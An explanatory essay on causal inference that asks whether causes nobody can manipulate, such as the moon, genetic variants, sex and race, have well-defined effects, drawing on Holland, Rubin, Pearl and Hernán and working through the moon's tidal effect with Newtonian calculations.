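# Causal effects of things nobody can manipulate: the moon, genetic variants and whether causation requires intervention

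## Causal effects, interventions and consistency

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with what would happen if something were different. For example, it can be used to estimate how many of a group of patients would die if all of them had a heart transplant, and how many if none did. Epidemiologists, economists and geneticists rely on its methods. Over the past fifty years statisticians have given it a precise vocabulary, but they disagree about whether that vocabulary applies to causes that nobody can change, or to causes where nobody can specify what changing them would involve.

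The moon is the stock example of a cause that humans cannot in practice manipulate. It causes the tides, and *Causation and Manipulability* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as uncontroversial. Genetic variants are similar. Mutations in BRCA1 cause many cases of breast cancer, but for most of the history of genetics nobody could alter a variant that a person had inherited. Yet many students learn a definition of causal effects that is about treatments. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, describe causality as "tied to an action (or manipulation, treatment, or intervention)". Hernán and Robins, in *Causal Inference* (2024), hold that meaningful causal inference needs well-defined interventions, and according to the publisher's description of the 2025 edition, dozens of universities use their book in courses. Both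 books cite the slogan "no causation without manipulation" with approval. Taken literally, the slogan implies that the moon has no causal effect on the sea. Either the definition is too narrow or an "action" need not be something that anybody could do.

### Potential outcomes

Imbens and Rubin explain the definition with the example of taking aspirin for a headache. Let A = 1 if a person takes a tablet at noon and A = 0 if she does not, and let Y be the number of hours her headache lasts. Before she decides, she has two potential outcomes, Y(1), the hours her headache would last with the tablet, and Y(0), the hours it would last without it. In general, Y(a) is the outcome a unit would have if the cause took the value a, where a unit is a person, a hospital or a stretch of coast at a particular time. The same person tomorrow counts as a different unit, since she may be more or less sensitive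 to aspirin by then. The causal effect for one unit is the difference Y(1) − Y(0).

Here are six people with invented numbers. The last two columns give what each person actually did and what happened.

| Person | Headache | Y(1) | Y(0) | Effect | Took tablet? | Hours observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | mild | 1 | 2 | −1 | no | 2 |
| Ben | mild | 3 | 3 | 0 | no | 3 |
| Cleo | mild | 2 | 4 | −2 | no | 4 |
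| Dev | severe | 6 | 5 | +1 | yes | 6 |
| Esra | severe | 3 | 6 | −3 | yes | 3 |
| Finn | severe | 6 | 7 | −1 | yes | 6 |
| **Average** | | **3.5** | **4.5** | **−1** | | |

The average causal effect, written E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean of the "Effect" column, where E stands for the average over the population. In this group aspirin shortens a headache by an hour on average, though it does nothing for Ben's headache and makes Dev's worse.

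A researcher sees only the last two columns of this table, and perhaps how bad each headache was. Dev took the tablet and his headache lasted six hours. No one can find out that it would have lasted only five without the tablet, because he cannot go back to noon and not take it. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Imbens and Rubin point out that George Bailey, in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, does see both of his potential outcomes, with the help of an angel.

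In this example, aspirin shortens a headache by one hour. We can't observe how long the same headache would last both with and without the tablet, so we might compare people who took it with people who didn't. The takers' headaches lasted five hours on average and the others' three, so aspirin seems to lengthen a headache by two hours.

### The three conditions

That comparison was misleading because the people who took aspirin were the ones with bad headaches. Researchers usually rely on three conditions to infer a causal effect from observed data, and the first fails here.

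Exchangeability means that the two groups would have had the same average outcome as each other if everyone had taken the tablet, and also if nobody had. The groups in the table are not exchangeable, because without tablets Dev, Esra and Finn would average six hours and the other three people would average three. Tossing a coin to decide who takes the tablet makes the groups exchangeable, at least when they are large. When nobody tossed a coin, researchers measure the things that might make the groups differ (call them L, here the severity of the headache) and assume exchangeability among people with the same L. Hernán and Robins stress that no data can confirm this assumption, because checking it would require outcomes that nobody observed.

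Positivity means that every level of L includes some people with each value of A. The six people fail this condition too. Everyone with a severe headache took a tablet and no one with a mild one did, so adjusting for severity cannot help, because people with equally severe headaches all made the same choice. The moon presents an extreme form of this problem if the comparison is with having no moon, since there is no second Earth without one.

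The remaining condition is consistency: if A = a, then Y = Y(a). A unit that in fact has the value a shows the outcome Y(a). When all three conditions hold, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks*, give the average causal effect as

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = the average over L of { E[Y | A = 1, L] − E[Y | A = 0, L] },

where the bar means "among those with". Everything on the right is observable.

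Consistency lets a researcher treat a group's observed outcome as its potential outcome under the treatment it received. *How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary prenatal program. Newborn mortality is 2.3 per 1,000 in the hospitals that use the program and 2.6 in those that do not. To calculate the program's effect, the researcher needs four numbers: each group's mortality with the program and without it. Consistency supplies two of them, because the program hospitals' mortality with the program is the observed 2.3 and the other hospitals' mortality without it is the observed 2.6. Exchangeability then allows the researcher to use each figure for the other group too, and the difference of −0.3 becomes a causal effect. Without consistency, the 2.3 need not be the potential outcome under any particular treatment, so the researcher has no basis for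 using it for the other group.

Consistency fails when the same treatment value "a" covers two different things. If the same headache lasts two hours after a fresh aspirin and five after a stale one, then Y(1) is both 2 and 5. The two tablets are versions of treatment, meaning different ways of having the same value of A. NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* gives an even plainer example, a study of paracetamol in which some patients take one dose a week and others take one a day.

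Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, show how such a failure affects a result. They imagine a perfect randomized trial in which people cycle either 30 miles a week or not at all, and the outcome is whether they lose five pounds. Unknown to the researcher, some rides are hilly and others flat. Some people would lose the weight only on hilly rides, and others only on flat ones, where they ride faster. These people have three potential outcomes, one each for hilly rides, flat rides and no cycling, so "the effect of cycling" depends on how many of them get each route. Randomization does not solve this problem, and a second trial with the same protocol and the same kind of people could produce a different estimate without any error.

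Multiple versions of a treatment are not a problem when they lead to the same outcome. Hernán and Robins note that a study of running need not specify whether people go clockwise or counterclockwise around the park, because experts agree that it makes no difference, though they might turn out to be mistaken. In this sense, an intervention is well defined when it is described precisely enough that the remaining vagueness does not affect the outcome. The data must also include people who received the intervention as described. For example, a researcher may clearly define the treatment as a transplant by a surgeon who has performed at least ten in the last five years, but have data only on surgeons who performed between five and nine.

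Consistency can also fail when an outcome that arises naturally differs from the one an intervention would produce, which matters most for causes like genes and body weight. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) includes the equality of these two outcomes in the condition. A trial satisfies this requirement almost by construction because someone intervenes, whereas nobody gave carriers of a BRCA1 mutation their mutation. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt, 2017) puts the requirement in terms of "non-invasive" interventions, meaning that setting everyone to the value x must not change the outcome for people who already have x. The data can inform us about a hypothetical intervention that meets this requirement, even if nobody could carry it out.

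### Structural causal models and do(x)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl starts somewhere else, with a model of how things work instead of an experiment. A structural causal model is a set of equations, each describing how one variable responds to its direct causes. Let S be 1 for a severe headache and 0 for a mild one, with half the population in each group. On average the six people in the table follow two equations:

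A = S

Y = 3 + 3S − A

Under the first equation, people take a tablet exactly when the headache is severe. Under the second, a mild headache lasts three hours and a severe one six, and a tablet shortens either by an hour. Setting A to 1, which Pearl writes do(A = 1), means replacing the first equation with A = 1 and leaving the second unchanged. Y then becomes 2 + 3S, which averages 3.5 hours. Under do(A = 0) it is 3 + 3S, which averages 4.5 hours. The difference is −1, the same as the average causal effect in the table, whereas comparing people who took a tablet with those who didn't gives a misleading +2.

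The do(x) operation doesn't require that anyone be able to set the variable, so Pearl sees no special difficulty about the moon, sex or obesity. In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl (2019) concludes that the operation applies equally to manipulable and non-manipulable variables.

The model does need things that arithmetic cannot supply. One is the direction of causation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward credits Chris Hitchcock with observing that the equation linking the tides to the moon's pull could just as well have the moon's pull on the left, and then it is unclear what justifies setting the moon's pull and calculating the tides. Another is the assumption that the remaining equations stay the same. Wang and colleagues point out that giving people a treatment may change how they behave or report their symptoms,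 in which case the equation for Y that held when people chose for themselves no longer holds. This is the worry about natural and imposed values in different notation, though Pearl regards consistency as a theorem, not an assumption.

Most researchers use Y(a) and do(a) interchangeably, but the two can give different answers. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, imagines two analysts who study the effect of gender on the score of a job application. Suppose being a man adds two points to the score through work experience and one point directly. The first analyst sets gender in a structural model, lets experience change along with it, and gets three. The second writes down potential outcomes, assumes that men and women with the same experience are exchangeable, and gets one. Both did the algebra correctly, but they imagined different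 changes. This typically happens when the cause is something like sex or race, which comes before nearly everything else one might measure about a person.

### Three meanings of "cannot be manipulated"

People who argue about such causes often say that a variable "cannot be manipulated", or that it can be "in principle", but they do not always mean the same thing by these phrases.

Sometimes people say a cause cannot be manipulated only because humans lack the means at present, and almost no one still treats that as an obstacle to defining its effects. Imbens and Rubin imagine a pill that alters only skin color, and point out that heart transplants did not exist a few hundred years ago either. Hernán and Robins note that scientists considered the effects of genetic variants sufficiently well defined before any technology existed for modifying genes. Daniel and colleagues find the BRCA1 case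 clear enough, because one can imagine that a mutation a child inherited had not been passed on, with all her other genes and her surroundings at that moment unchanged. Feasibility does matter to people who want to act on the result. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), on why exams treat some groups unfairly, considers only interventions that human agents could carry out, because the aim is to repair the exam.

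Interventions that the laws of nature rule out raise a harder problem. Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist whom Pearl quotes on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), finds it easier to imagine a patient taking pill A instead of pill B with the rest of the universe unchanged than to imagine what else would have had to differ for yesterday's temperature to be 30 degrees instead of 40. Temperature is tied to wind and air pressure, and no engineering could separate them completely. The moon's case is much easier if an intervention doesn't need a human agent. Woodward's current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article treats an intervention as a suitable outside process with "no essential connection with human action", so a passing star would do. But his conditions on interventions also raise the pressing question of whether anything could alter the moon's pull without affecting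 the sea in some other way.

Some changes are impossible to imagine without changing who the person is. Imbens and Rubin give the example "She has long hair because she is a girl" and find no action in it that would have made her a boy. Daniel and colleagues consider the claim that a group of Caucasians would have had a lower risk of some disease "had they been Afro-Caribbean". This leaves open whether they would have been Afro-Caribbean from conception, whose genes they would have had, and which family would have brought them up. Each answer yields a possible study of a different effect, and some of the answers seem to describe other people altogether.

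Obesity belongs under none of these headings because people gain and lose weight all the time. The complaint about obesity is that there are too many ways to change it, which is a problem with consistency, not manipulability.

### Being a cause and having an effect of a certain size

Critics had accused mainstream epidemiology of recognizing only causes that people can currently manipulate. In their reply, Daniel and colleagues distinguish the claim that "exposure E is a cause of disease D" from the claim that E raises the risk of D by, say, 20 percent. They write that it would be very strange to say that sex or race cannot be E in the first claim. To understand the second, a reader has to know what is being compared with what.

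Even an ordinary treatment can be a cause when its average effect is zero. Hernán and Robins have a table of 20 members of Zeus's family in which ten would die with a heart transplant and ten without one, so the average causal effect is exactly zero. Yet the transplant would kill six of them and save another six, so it is a cause of both death and survival in that family. For the cyclists, the claim that there is a causal effect holds whatever the route, but the size of the effect has no single value until somebody specifies the hills. Similarly, we can say that the moon causes the tides without settling on an alternative, but how much of the tide is due to the moon depends on whether we compare it with no moon or with a moon farther away.

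This removes much of the disagreement, since some of the people who insist that race is a cause and some of those who refuse to estimate "the effect of race" are not contradicting each other. Some disagreement remains, partly because when a cause is vaguely defined, it can be hard to establish from data even that it is a cause. Which background factors a researcher has to adjust for depends on which change she has in mind, and if she has none in mind, she cannot tell whether she has adjusted for the right ones. Hernán and Robins therefore say that obesity predicts death, but leave open whether it is a cause, as smoking is of lung cancer, or only a predictor, as carrying a lighter is.

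Pearl holds that the effect of obesity on mortality has a definite size, whether or not anyone knows it. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) defines this effect by the smallest change that would establish a given level of obesity, with no reference to diet, exercise or any other route. Hernán and Robins reply to this kind of view that a change with no specified route, such as instantly turning an obese body into a lean one, may be one that no person ever undergoes, and that in that case the deaths in the data have no bearing on it.

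## An examination result and the rule "no causation without manipulation"

Paul Holland, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, an American exam designer, used an exam result to explain what can be a cause. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), he compares three explanations of why a student did well: she is a woman, she studied, or her teacher coached her. He accepts the coaching as a cause, rejects her being a woman, and leaves studying undecided.

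The coaching explanation means that the teacher coached the student when he could have chosen not to, and that she would have got a lower mark without his help. Being a woman, however, is a property she has, and nobody did it to her. Holland thinks that saying she did well because she is a woman can only mean that women did better than men on this exam, which is an association.

Studying is a difficult case because it is voluntary. Holland doubts that an experimenter could make a student study, or not study, in a way that others could verify. The experimenter could prevent her from studying, but the cause would then be something imposed on her, much like the coaching. The experimenter could also define studying as a number of hours with "nose in book", but Holland thinks this only measures another property of the student.

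Later in the article, Holland describes a study that avoids much of this trouble. Researchers encourage some students to study certain material and leave others alone, then record who studied and how everyone scored. If the encouragement affects scores only by getting people to study, researchers can learn something about the effect of studying. Here Holland treats studying as a cause with potential outcomes, but he does not explain why this has become acceptable. Presumably it helps that the experimenter can now influence studying, which would make what counts as a proper cause depend partly on the experimenter's ingenuity.

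### Why attributes have no effects

Holland starts by defining an effect as the difference between two potential outcomes of the same unit. Defining an effect therefore takes two causes. Coaching, for example, has an effect only relative to no coaching or to some other kind of preparation. Both outcomes must make sense for the same student, so she must be "potentially exposable" to either cause. Holland requires only that causes "could, in principle, be treatments in experiments", even if cost or ethics rules out running the experiment.

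He then claims that a unit's attributes could not have been different. If the student's sex changed, she would no longer be the same unit. So there is no mark she would have received as a man, and therefore no difference between marks to call an effect.

Four students with invented marks show what this does to the data:

| Student | Coached? | Mark | Y(coached) | Y(not coached) | Y(woman) | Y(man) |
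|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita (woman) | yes | 80 | 80 | 70 | 80 | – |
| Hana (woman) | no | 74 | 82 | 74 | 74 | – |
| Ivo (man) | yes | 72 | 72 | 66 | – | 72 |
| Jon (man) | no | 60 | 70 | 60 | – | 60 |

Gita would have got 70 without coaching, so the coaching raised her mark by 10. Nobody can observe that 70, but Holland's model includes it. According to Holland, the dashes stand for marks that do not exist. The women average 77 and the men 66. We can report that gap of 11 marks, but it is not an average of effects on anybody.

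Holland applies the restriction widely. He calls a diagram with an arrow from an attribute to an outcome meaningless. He also objects to a social science textbook's hypothesis that a pupil's scholastic achievement affects the choice of secondary school, because he finds it hard to see how achievement could be a treatment in an experiment. This example seems less convincing than the student's sex, because a pupil could surely have got better grades in primary school and still have been the same pupil. Holland treats "it could not have been otherwise" and "it could not be a treatment" as one test, but only the second is true of achievement, which an experimenter has no way to assign directly.

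### Rubin's slogan

The idea that one unit has several potential outcomes comes from agriculture. The earliest explicit version Holland found is in a 1935 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, in which each plot of land has a "true" yield under every treatment in a trial, although it receives only one. In a field trial, the treatments are obvious, and any plot could clearly have received any of them. In the 1970s the statistician Donald Rubin applied the idea to causal questions in general, including those where nobody had run an experiment. Without an experiment, it is often much less obvious what the treatments are and whether every unit could have received each of them.

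Imbens and Rubin trace "no causation without manipulation" to a paper that Rubin published in 1975. Holland recalls that he and Rubin made up the motto together. Rubin's *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects* (1978) explains that randomized designs are appealing because they make conclusions about causal effects less sensitive to the assumptions a researcher brings to the data. The economist James Heckman has complained that Rubin denies in the same paper that sex can have a causal effect on intelligence.

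Rubin had a practical motive. The Incidental Economist's blog post *Methods (kinda): Rubin on Rubin and Campbell* quotes a 2010 article in which he says that, perhaps because of his background in physics, it made no sense to him to discuss estimators before knowing what they were supposed to estimate. Describing an experiment is a good way to work that out. To describe one for "the effect of coaching", a researcher has to decide how many hours of coaching students get, who coaches them, and what the other students do in the meantime. These decisions define the comparison she wants to make, even if she will only ever have observational data.

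Rubin's comment on Holland's article is titled "Which Ifs Have Causal Answers". *Methods*, an earlier post on The Incidental Economist, reports that Rubin considers a causal problem ill defined when nobody can conceive of the alternative. The blogger's example is the effect of gender on wages. In the 2010 article, Rubin considers the claim that a girl did well on a literature test because she is a girl. Her mark as a girl is known, but her mark as a boy depends on how she was "converted", which could mean an operation at birth, hormone injections at puberty, or dressing as a boy from the age of two. Unless all of these lead to the same mark, Y(boy) has no single value. This is the problem of versions of treatment, which also affected the cyclists on hilly and flat routes.

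Rubin and Holland reach the same conclusion for reasons that do not fit together well. Holland thinks there is no mark that the girl would have got as a boy, while Rubin thinks there are too many. If she could have had an operation at birth and grown up as a boy, then she could have been a boy in at least one sense, and Holland was wrong to say that she would have been a different unit. If Holland was right, Rubin's list describes various things that might happen to a girl, and none of them bears on what she would have scored as a boy.

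The choice between them matters because vagueness can be fixed. Imbens and Rubin say that many of the questions they exclude become acceptable once someone specifies the intervention, and that causal claims differ by degree in how well defined they are. Their intermediate example is a woman who got a good job a year ago because she went to college. We know roughly what the alternative is, but without college she might have joined the military or an artists' colony, and the job she would have had depends on which. By this standard, claims about sex are much less well defined than claims about college, but the difference is still one of degree, whereas Holland counts only the claims about college as causal.

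### Ravens, kittens and lizards

In his article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Woodward says it is not very clear what Holland and Rubin mean by a cause that nobody can manipulate, and then offers a sympathetic reconstruction. On any theory that ties causes to manipulation, a cause must be able to vary for the same object. A particle can be in one position or another and remain the same particle, so position meets this requirement.

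Suppose instead that a variable called "animal" has the values lizard, kitten and raven. We have no coherent idea of what it would be to turn a raven into a kitten, since the result would not be the same animal. So "being a raven" is not a cause on this account, however reliably it goes with black feathers. In Woodward's more extreme example, no physical object can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it, and this may well be a law of nature. But being a physical object does not cause this limitation, because nothing could exist without being physical, at least as far as we can conceive.

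This version improves on Holland's in one respect. It requires only that the same thing could have had either value, and does not depend on what an experimenter could do or on anything special about people. A pupil's achievement meets this requirement, though Holland rejected it as a cause.

Readers still disagree about whether being a raven causes blackness. Some find it obvious that it does, and Pearl's method seems to support them. For example, let X be 1 for a kitten and 0 for a lizard, let Y be 1 for a warm-blooded animal and 0 for a cold-blooded one, and write the equation Y = X. Setting X to 0 changes Y to 0, so being a kitten rather than a lizard causes warm blood. The arithmetic works whether or not anyone can make sense of a kitten becoming a lizard. Others think this shows that the method is too permissive. They would replace "being a raven" with the genes and biochemical pathways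 that produce the pigment, since we understand what it would mean to change those.

The replacement has some merit. An albino raven is white and still a raven, so the pigment can change while the species stays the same, and a claim about the pathway identifies which of the many differences between ravens and other birds is responsible for the color. But if someone asks why the birds in one nest are black and those in another are white, it is a good answer to say that the black ones are ravens and the white ones are egrets. She is comparing two kinds of bird, not asking what would happen to any one of them. Much of the disagreement is about whether a causal claim can be about a difference between kinds or has to imply something about a change in a single individual. Holland assumed the latter when he defined an effect.

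### Does the argument rule out such causes?

The journal printed Holland's article with four comments and his rejoinder. Rubin, the economist Clive Granger and the philosopher Clark Glymour each wrote one of the comments. Glymour titled his "Statistics and Metaphysics", and Holland's argument does include a metaphysical claim, that a woman could not have been a man and remained the same unit.

Holland's formal version of the argument makes it easy to miss his assumption that a unit could not have had a different value of an attribute. For an attribute with values a and b, he defines Y(a) only for units that have a, and Y(b) only for units that have b. No unit has both, so Y(a) − Y(b) is not defined for any unit. But no student in the table was both coached and not coached, and Holland still allows each student two potential marks, one with coaching and one without. The dashes appear in the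 other columns only because he has already assumed that Gita could not have been a man. Anyone who thinks she could have been can fill them in, and the algebra does not rule this out.

Heckman raises a different objection. Hainmueller, in *Causation and Manipulation II*, a post on a Harvard blog, quotes him as saying that Holland confuses defining a causal effect, which is "a purely mental act", with the difficulty of estimating it. Heckman argues that our inability to randomly assign gender has no bearing on whether gender affects earnings. He is right that definition comes before estimation, but his reading of Holland's article is not quite fair. Holland explicitly allows experiments that nobody could carry out, and he excludes sex because the unit would not survive the change. Heckman's point also does not answer Rubin's worry. Even if defining an effect is a mental act, a person who imagines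 Gita as a man still has to decide exactly what to imagine.

In *Causality in the Social Sciences* (1988), the sociologist Margaret Mooney Marini and the statistician Burton Singer reject the idea that problems of measurement should dictate what counts as a cause, and call Holland's position "antithetical to our own". They also observe that people prefer to single out events and intrusions as causes. We say that a spark caused a fire, although the fire also needed flammable material, and that divorce made a woman poor, although the division of labor in her marriage contributed too. Marini and Singer think these preferences reflect the uses we have for causal claims, not what the claims mean. The same could be true of preferring coaching to being a woman as the cause of the mark. Coaching is more useful to mention because a school can provide it, but that does not show that her sex had no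 effect on the mark.

Smoking is also a problem for the rule. Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, points out that nearly everyone accepts that smoking causes lung cancer, yet hardly anyone has specified what manipulation would make people smoke. This doesn't seem to matter, because smokers get lung cancer at a higher rate however they came to smoke. Greiner asks what is left of the rule if this is right. The answer is probably a requirement that different ways of bringing about the cause lead to about the same outcome, which smoking meets and "being a boy" may not. This requirement is much weaker than the rule, because a cause can meet it without anyone naming a manipulation.

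Holland also uses smoking to illustrate how hard it can be to tell an attribute from a cause. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smokers might differ genetically from nonsmokers, and that the genes might account for their lung cancer. Holland reads the replies to Fisher, such as the finding that people who stopped smoking had lower rates, as attempts to show that smoking is a cause and not a sign of a genetic attribute. Fisher's suggestion implied that the two groups were not exchangeable, but it was compatible with a smoker having been able to be a nonsmoker. It threatened the smoking hypothesis only if the genes, or something that went with them, could themselves produce cancer, so it is hard to explain Fisher's worry if attributes never have effects.

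"She did well because she is a woman" is still not a clear claim, but Holland's conclusion is more modest than the slogan. When he denies that attributes are causes, he means that nobody can define a causal effect for them. He grants that Aristotle distinguished several meanings of "cause" and says he is concerned with only one. So his argument does not show that being a woman plays no part in how students do on exams. Suppose the examiner sees the names on the papers and gives women a few extra marks. Being a woman then helped Gita, in a plain sense of the word. Holland could answer that the cause was the name the examiner saw, which someone could have covered up, and studies that vary a person's apparent sex or race rely on this. He has established that a question about the size of an effect has no answer until we know what to compare her mark with. Rubin's argument is enough to support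 that conclusion, without the claim that she could not have been a man.

### The rule today

Holland kept to the rule. *Causes*, a page of online notes on the slogan, quotes his 2003 report on causation and race, which describes causes as "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess". The rule is also still taught. "There is no causation without manipulation" is the second item in *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide published by Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP), a network of researchers who run field experiments.

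The rule's more careful defenders now argue mainly that it is useful. Imbens (2020), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, admits that the rule makes it hard to talk about the effects of race or gender. He still finds it helpful to insist on a manipulation, even a theoretical one, and says that this suits economists because they want to advise on policy. He also mentions a technical advantage, which is that researchers have to understand what determines the causes they study but can take attributes as given. To estimate the effect of coaching, for example, we need to know why some students got coached, but not why some students are women.

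Imbens recalls a discussion of "the causal effect of child poverty" in a 1995 doctoral course with Rubin. They considered the question ill posed because a government could end a child's poverty by giving the parents money or, far more drastically, by moving the child to a richer family. The discussion eventually led to a study of lottery winners. Following the rule gives that study a clear comparison, and its results bear on what happens when a family receives money, but it also narrows the question. Someone who asks what poverty does to children may also be thinking of the neighborhood, the school and the parents' worries before the money arrived, and a single windfall doesn't change all of these.

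Pearl calls the denial that such variables can be causes a "misguided doctrine". On the other side, Imbens cites the statistician David Cox, who argued in 1992 that it must make sense, in the context in question, for the individual to have had a different value of the variable, and so "in most situations" gender is not a causal variable. Cox's version is milder than Holland's, since it leaves room for situations in which gender is a causal variable. Hernán applies Rubin's argument to conditions like obesity, which can be changed, by requiring that the intervention be well defined.

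## The moon and the tides: the size of the effect and how it is known

Nobody has moved the moon or changed its mass, but physicists can calculate the size of its effect on the sea and how that effect would change if the moon were lighter, farther away or missing. They need only Newton's law of gravity and a little algebra.

### From gravity to the tide

The moon pulls on everything on Earth, and the pull gets weaker with distance. An object at a distance r from the moon accelerates toward it at GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant and M is the moon's mass, 7.34 × 10²² kg. The center of the Earth is about 384,000 km from the moon. The point on the surface closest to the moon is one Earth radius (6,370 km) nearer, and the point on the opposite side is that much farther. The acceleration is 34.35 millionths of a meter per second squared at the near point, 33.22 at the center and 32.15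 at the far point.

Only the differences between these pulls raise tides. The Earth as a whole accelerates toward the moon at the middle rate, and water with the same acceleration would stay in place relative to the seabed. But the moon pulls the water on the near side about 1.1 units more strongly than it pulls the Earth as a whole, and the water on the far side about 1.1 units less strongly. Water therefore tends to pile up on both sides, and a coast that turns past both bulges has two high tides a day.

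To get a general formula, let d be the distance between the two centers and R the Earth's radius. The pull at the near point is GM/(d − R)², which equals (GM/d²) × 1/(1 − R/d)². Since R/d is only about 1/60, the last factor is very close to 1 + 2R/d. So the pull at the near point is approximately

GM/d² + 2GMR/d³

and subtracting the pull at the center, GM/d², leaves

tidal acceleration ≈ 2GMR/d³.

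The moon's tidal acceleration is 2 × (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × (7.34 × 10²²) × (6.37 × 10⁶) / (3.84 × 10⁸)³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ m/s², roughly one nine-millionth of the Earth's own gravity. For the sun, with a mass of 1.99 × 10³⁰ kg and a distance of 1.50 × 10¹¹ m, it is about 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ m/s². The sun pulls on the Earth nearly 180 times as hard as the moon does, but it raises less than half as much tide because it is about 390 times as far away and tidal acceleration falls with the cube of the distance.

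If a deep ocean covered the whole Earth and had time to settle into shape, the difference between high and low water would be three quarters of the tidal acceleration multiplied by R/g, where g is the Earth's gravity, 9.81 m/s². This comes to 54 cm for the moon and 24 cm for the sun.

### Three moons that do not exist

The formula also gives the tidal force that a different moon would produce. The force is proportional to the moon's mass, M, so a moon of half the mass would produce half the force. It is inversely proportional to the cube of the distance, so a moon twice as far away would produce one eighth of the force. The last column of the table adds the sun's 24 cm, for days when the sun and moon line up.

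| Moon | Lunar tidal acceleration (10⁻⁶ m/s²) | Ideal tide from the moon (cm) | With the sun in line (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 1.10 | 54 | 78 |
| Half the mass | 0.55 | 27 | 51 |
| Twice the distance | 0.14 | 7 | 31 |
| No moon | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Each row is a potential outcome for the same sea, and we observe only the first. The moon's causal effect is 54 cm compared with no moon, and 47 cm compared with a moon twice as far away. The last row shows that "the moon causes the tides" is slightly loose, because without a moon there would still be two small high tides a day.

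### What the ideal ocean leaves out

No real coast has the tide shown in the table. The main lunar tide has a range of about 5.4 m at Eastport in Maine, 1.2 m at San Francisco, 46 cm at Hilo in Hawaii and 8 cm at Biloxi on the Gulf of Mexico. The moon's force on the water varies far less than that from place to place. The tides differ because continents stop the bulges from traveling around the globe, and friction on the seabed slows the water. The water in each basin also sloshes back and forth at a natural rhythm, and if the moon's push comes at nearly that rhythm, the tide builds up, like a child's swing pushed in time.

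In the 1770s the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote equations for how a moving ocean responds to the tidal force. In his theory the response depends on how often the force repeats as well as how strong it is, and tide gauge records agree with this. The sun's tidal force is about 45 percent of the moon's, but the sun's main tide is 16 percent as large as the moon's at Eastport, 40 percent at Hilo and 85 percent at Biloxi. The percentages differ because the two forces repeat at slightly different intervals, and each basin amplifies one more than the other.

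The formula gives the force and an estimate of the tide on a planet without land. Calculating the tide in a particular harbor requires solving Laplace's equations with the real coastlines and depths. In these equations the response is proportional to the force, so halving the moon's mass would halve its tide at both Eastport and Biloxi.

### How people found out

People have known since ancient times that the tides follow the moon. The Greek navigator Pytheas connected them in the fourth century BC, and sailors had rules for predicting high water from the moon long before anyone could explain why the rules worked. Truman State University's *Newton Tides* notes that an explanation was still missing in Newton's time. The dispute was over how to interpret the association. Descartes's followers attributed it to pressure that the moon transmits through an invisible fluid. Johannes Kepler proposed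 in 1609 that the moon attracts the sea, an idea Galileo rejected with some scorn.

Galileo explained the tides by the Earth's motion, first in 1616 and again in his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* in 1632. The Earth's daily rotation and its yearly motion around the sun carry a place on its surface in the same direction for half of each day and in opposite directions for the other half. Galileo thought that every ocean basin must therefore keep speeding up and slowing down, making its water slosh, as he had seen water do in a boat carrying fresh water to Venice. According to Museo Galileo's *Dialogo sopra i due massimi sistemi del mondo*, he believed that the tides were physical proof that the Earth moves.

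Galileo's mechanism produces one high tide a day, but most coasts have two. He attributed the second to complications such as the depth and shape of the sea. In 1616 he also claimed that Lisbon had a single daily tide. Graney (2024) points out in *Galileo and Buonamici on the Tides of the Sea* that it does not. A correspondent told Galileo in 1629 and 1630 where single daily tides do occur, but he did not use the information. In the *Dialogue* (translation on the website Famous Trials), he admits a monthly cycle that "seems to originate from the motion of the moon", but says it only alters the size of tides that have another cause.

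The mechanism also fails physically, because the yearly motion accelerates the Earth and its oceans together and so cannot make the water slosh relative to the seabed. We had to subtract the pull at the Earth's center for the same reason.

Newton's *Principia* of 1687 derived the tidal force from the law of gravity that also accounts for the orbits of the planets. His figure for the sun's tidal force is equivalent to 0.51 × 10⁻⁶ m/s², almost exactly the modern value. He could not vary the sun or the moon, but his law had independent support and made predictions about the tides that the rival theories did not.

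The timing of the tides is one piece of evidence that the moon causes them. The sun returns to the same place in the sky every 24 hours, but the moon takes about 24 hours and 50 minutes, because it moves along its orbit while the Earth turns. If the moon raises two bulges in the ocean, high water should come every 12.42 hours, as the main tide does on most coasts. Galileo's mechanism depends on the direction of the sun, so it repeats every 24 hours and cannot produce a tide that arrives 50 minutes later each day.

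The size of the tides also changes over a fortnight. *Variations in the Range of the Tides*, from NOAA, the American agency that publishes tide tables, explains that the pulls of the sun and moon reinforce each other at new and full moon, producing larger than average tides (spring tides). When the moon is at its first or third quarter, the two pulls act at right angles and partly cancel, producing smaller neap tides. On the ideal ocean the range would go from 78 cm down to 29 cm and back. The lunar theory also accounts for the single daily tides that Galileo's theory predicted. When the moon is well north or south of the equator, the two tidal bulges are lopsided, and NOAA shows that some places then pass through only one of them.

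### The moon's changing distance

The closest thing to an experiment is the natural change in the moon's distance each month. The moon's orbit is an ellipse, and *Perigean Spring Tides*, an online explainer, gives distances of about 363,000 km at the nearest point (perigee) and 405,000 km at the farthest (apogee). Tidal force is inversely proportional to the cube of distance, and (405/363)³ is about 1.39, so the moon's tidal force is about 39 percent stronger at perigee than at apogee. If the moon raises the tides as this formula implies, they should be larger around perigee and smaller around apogee.

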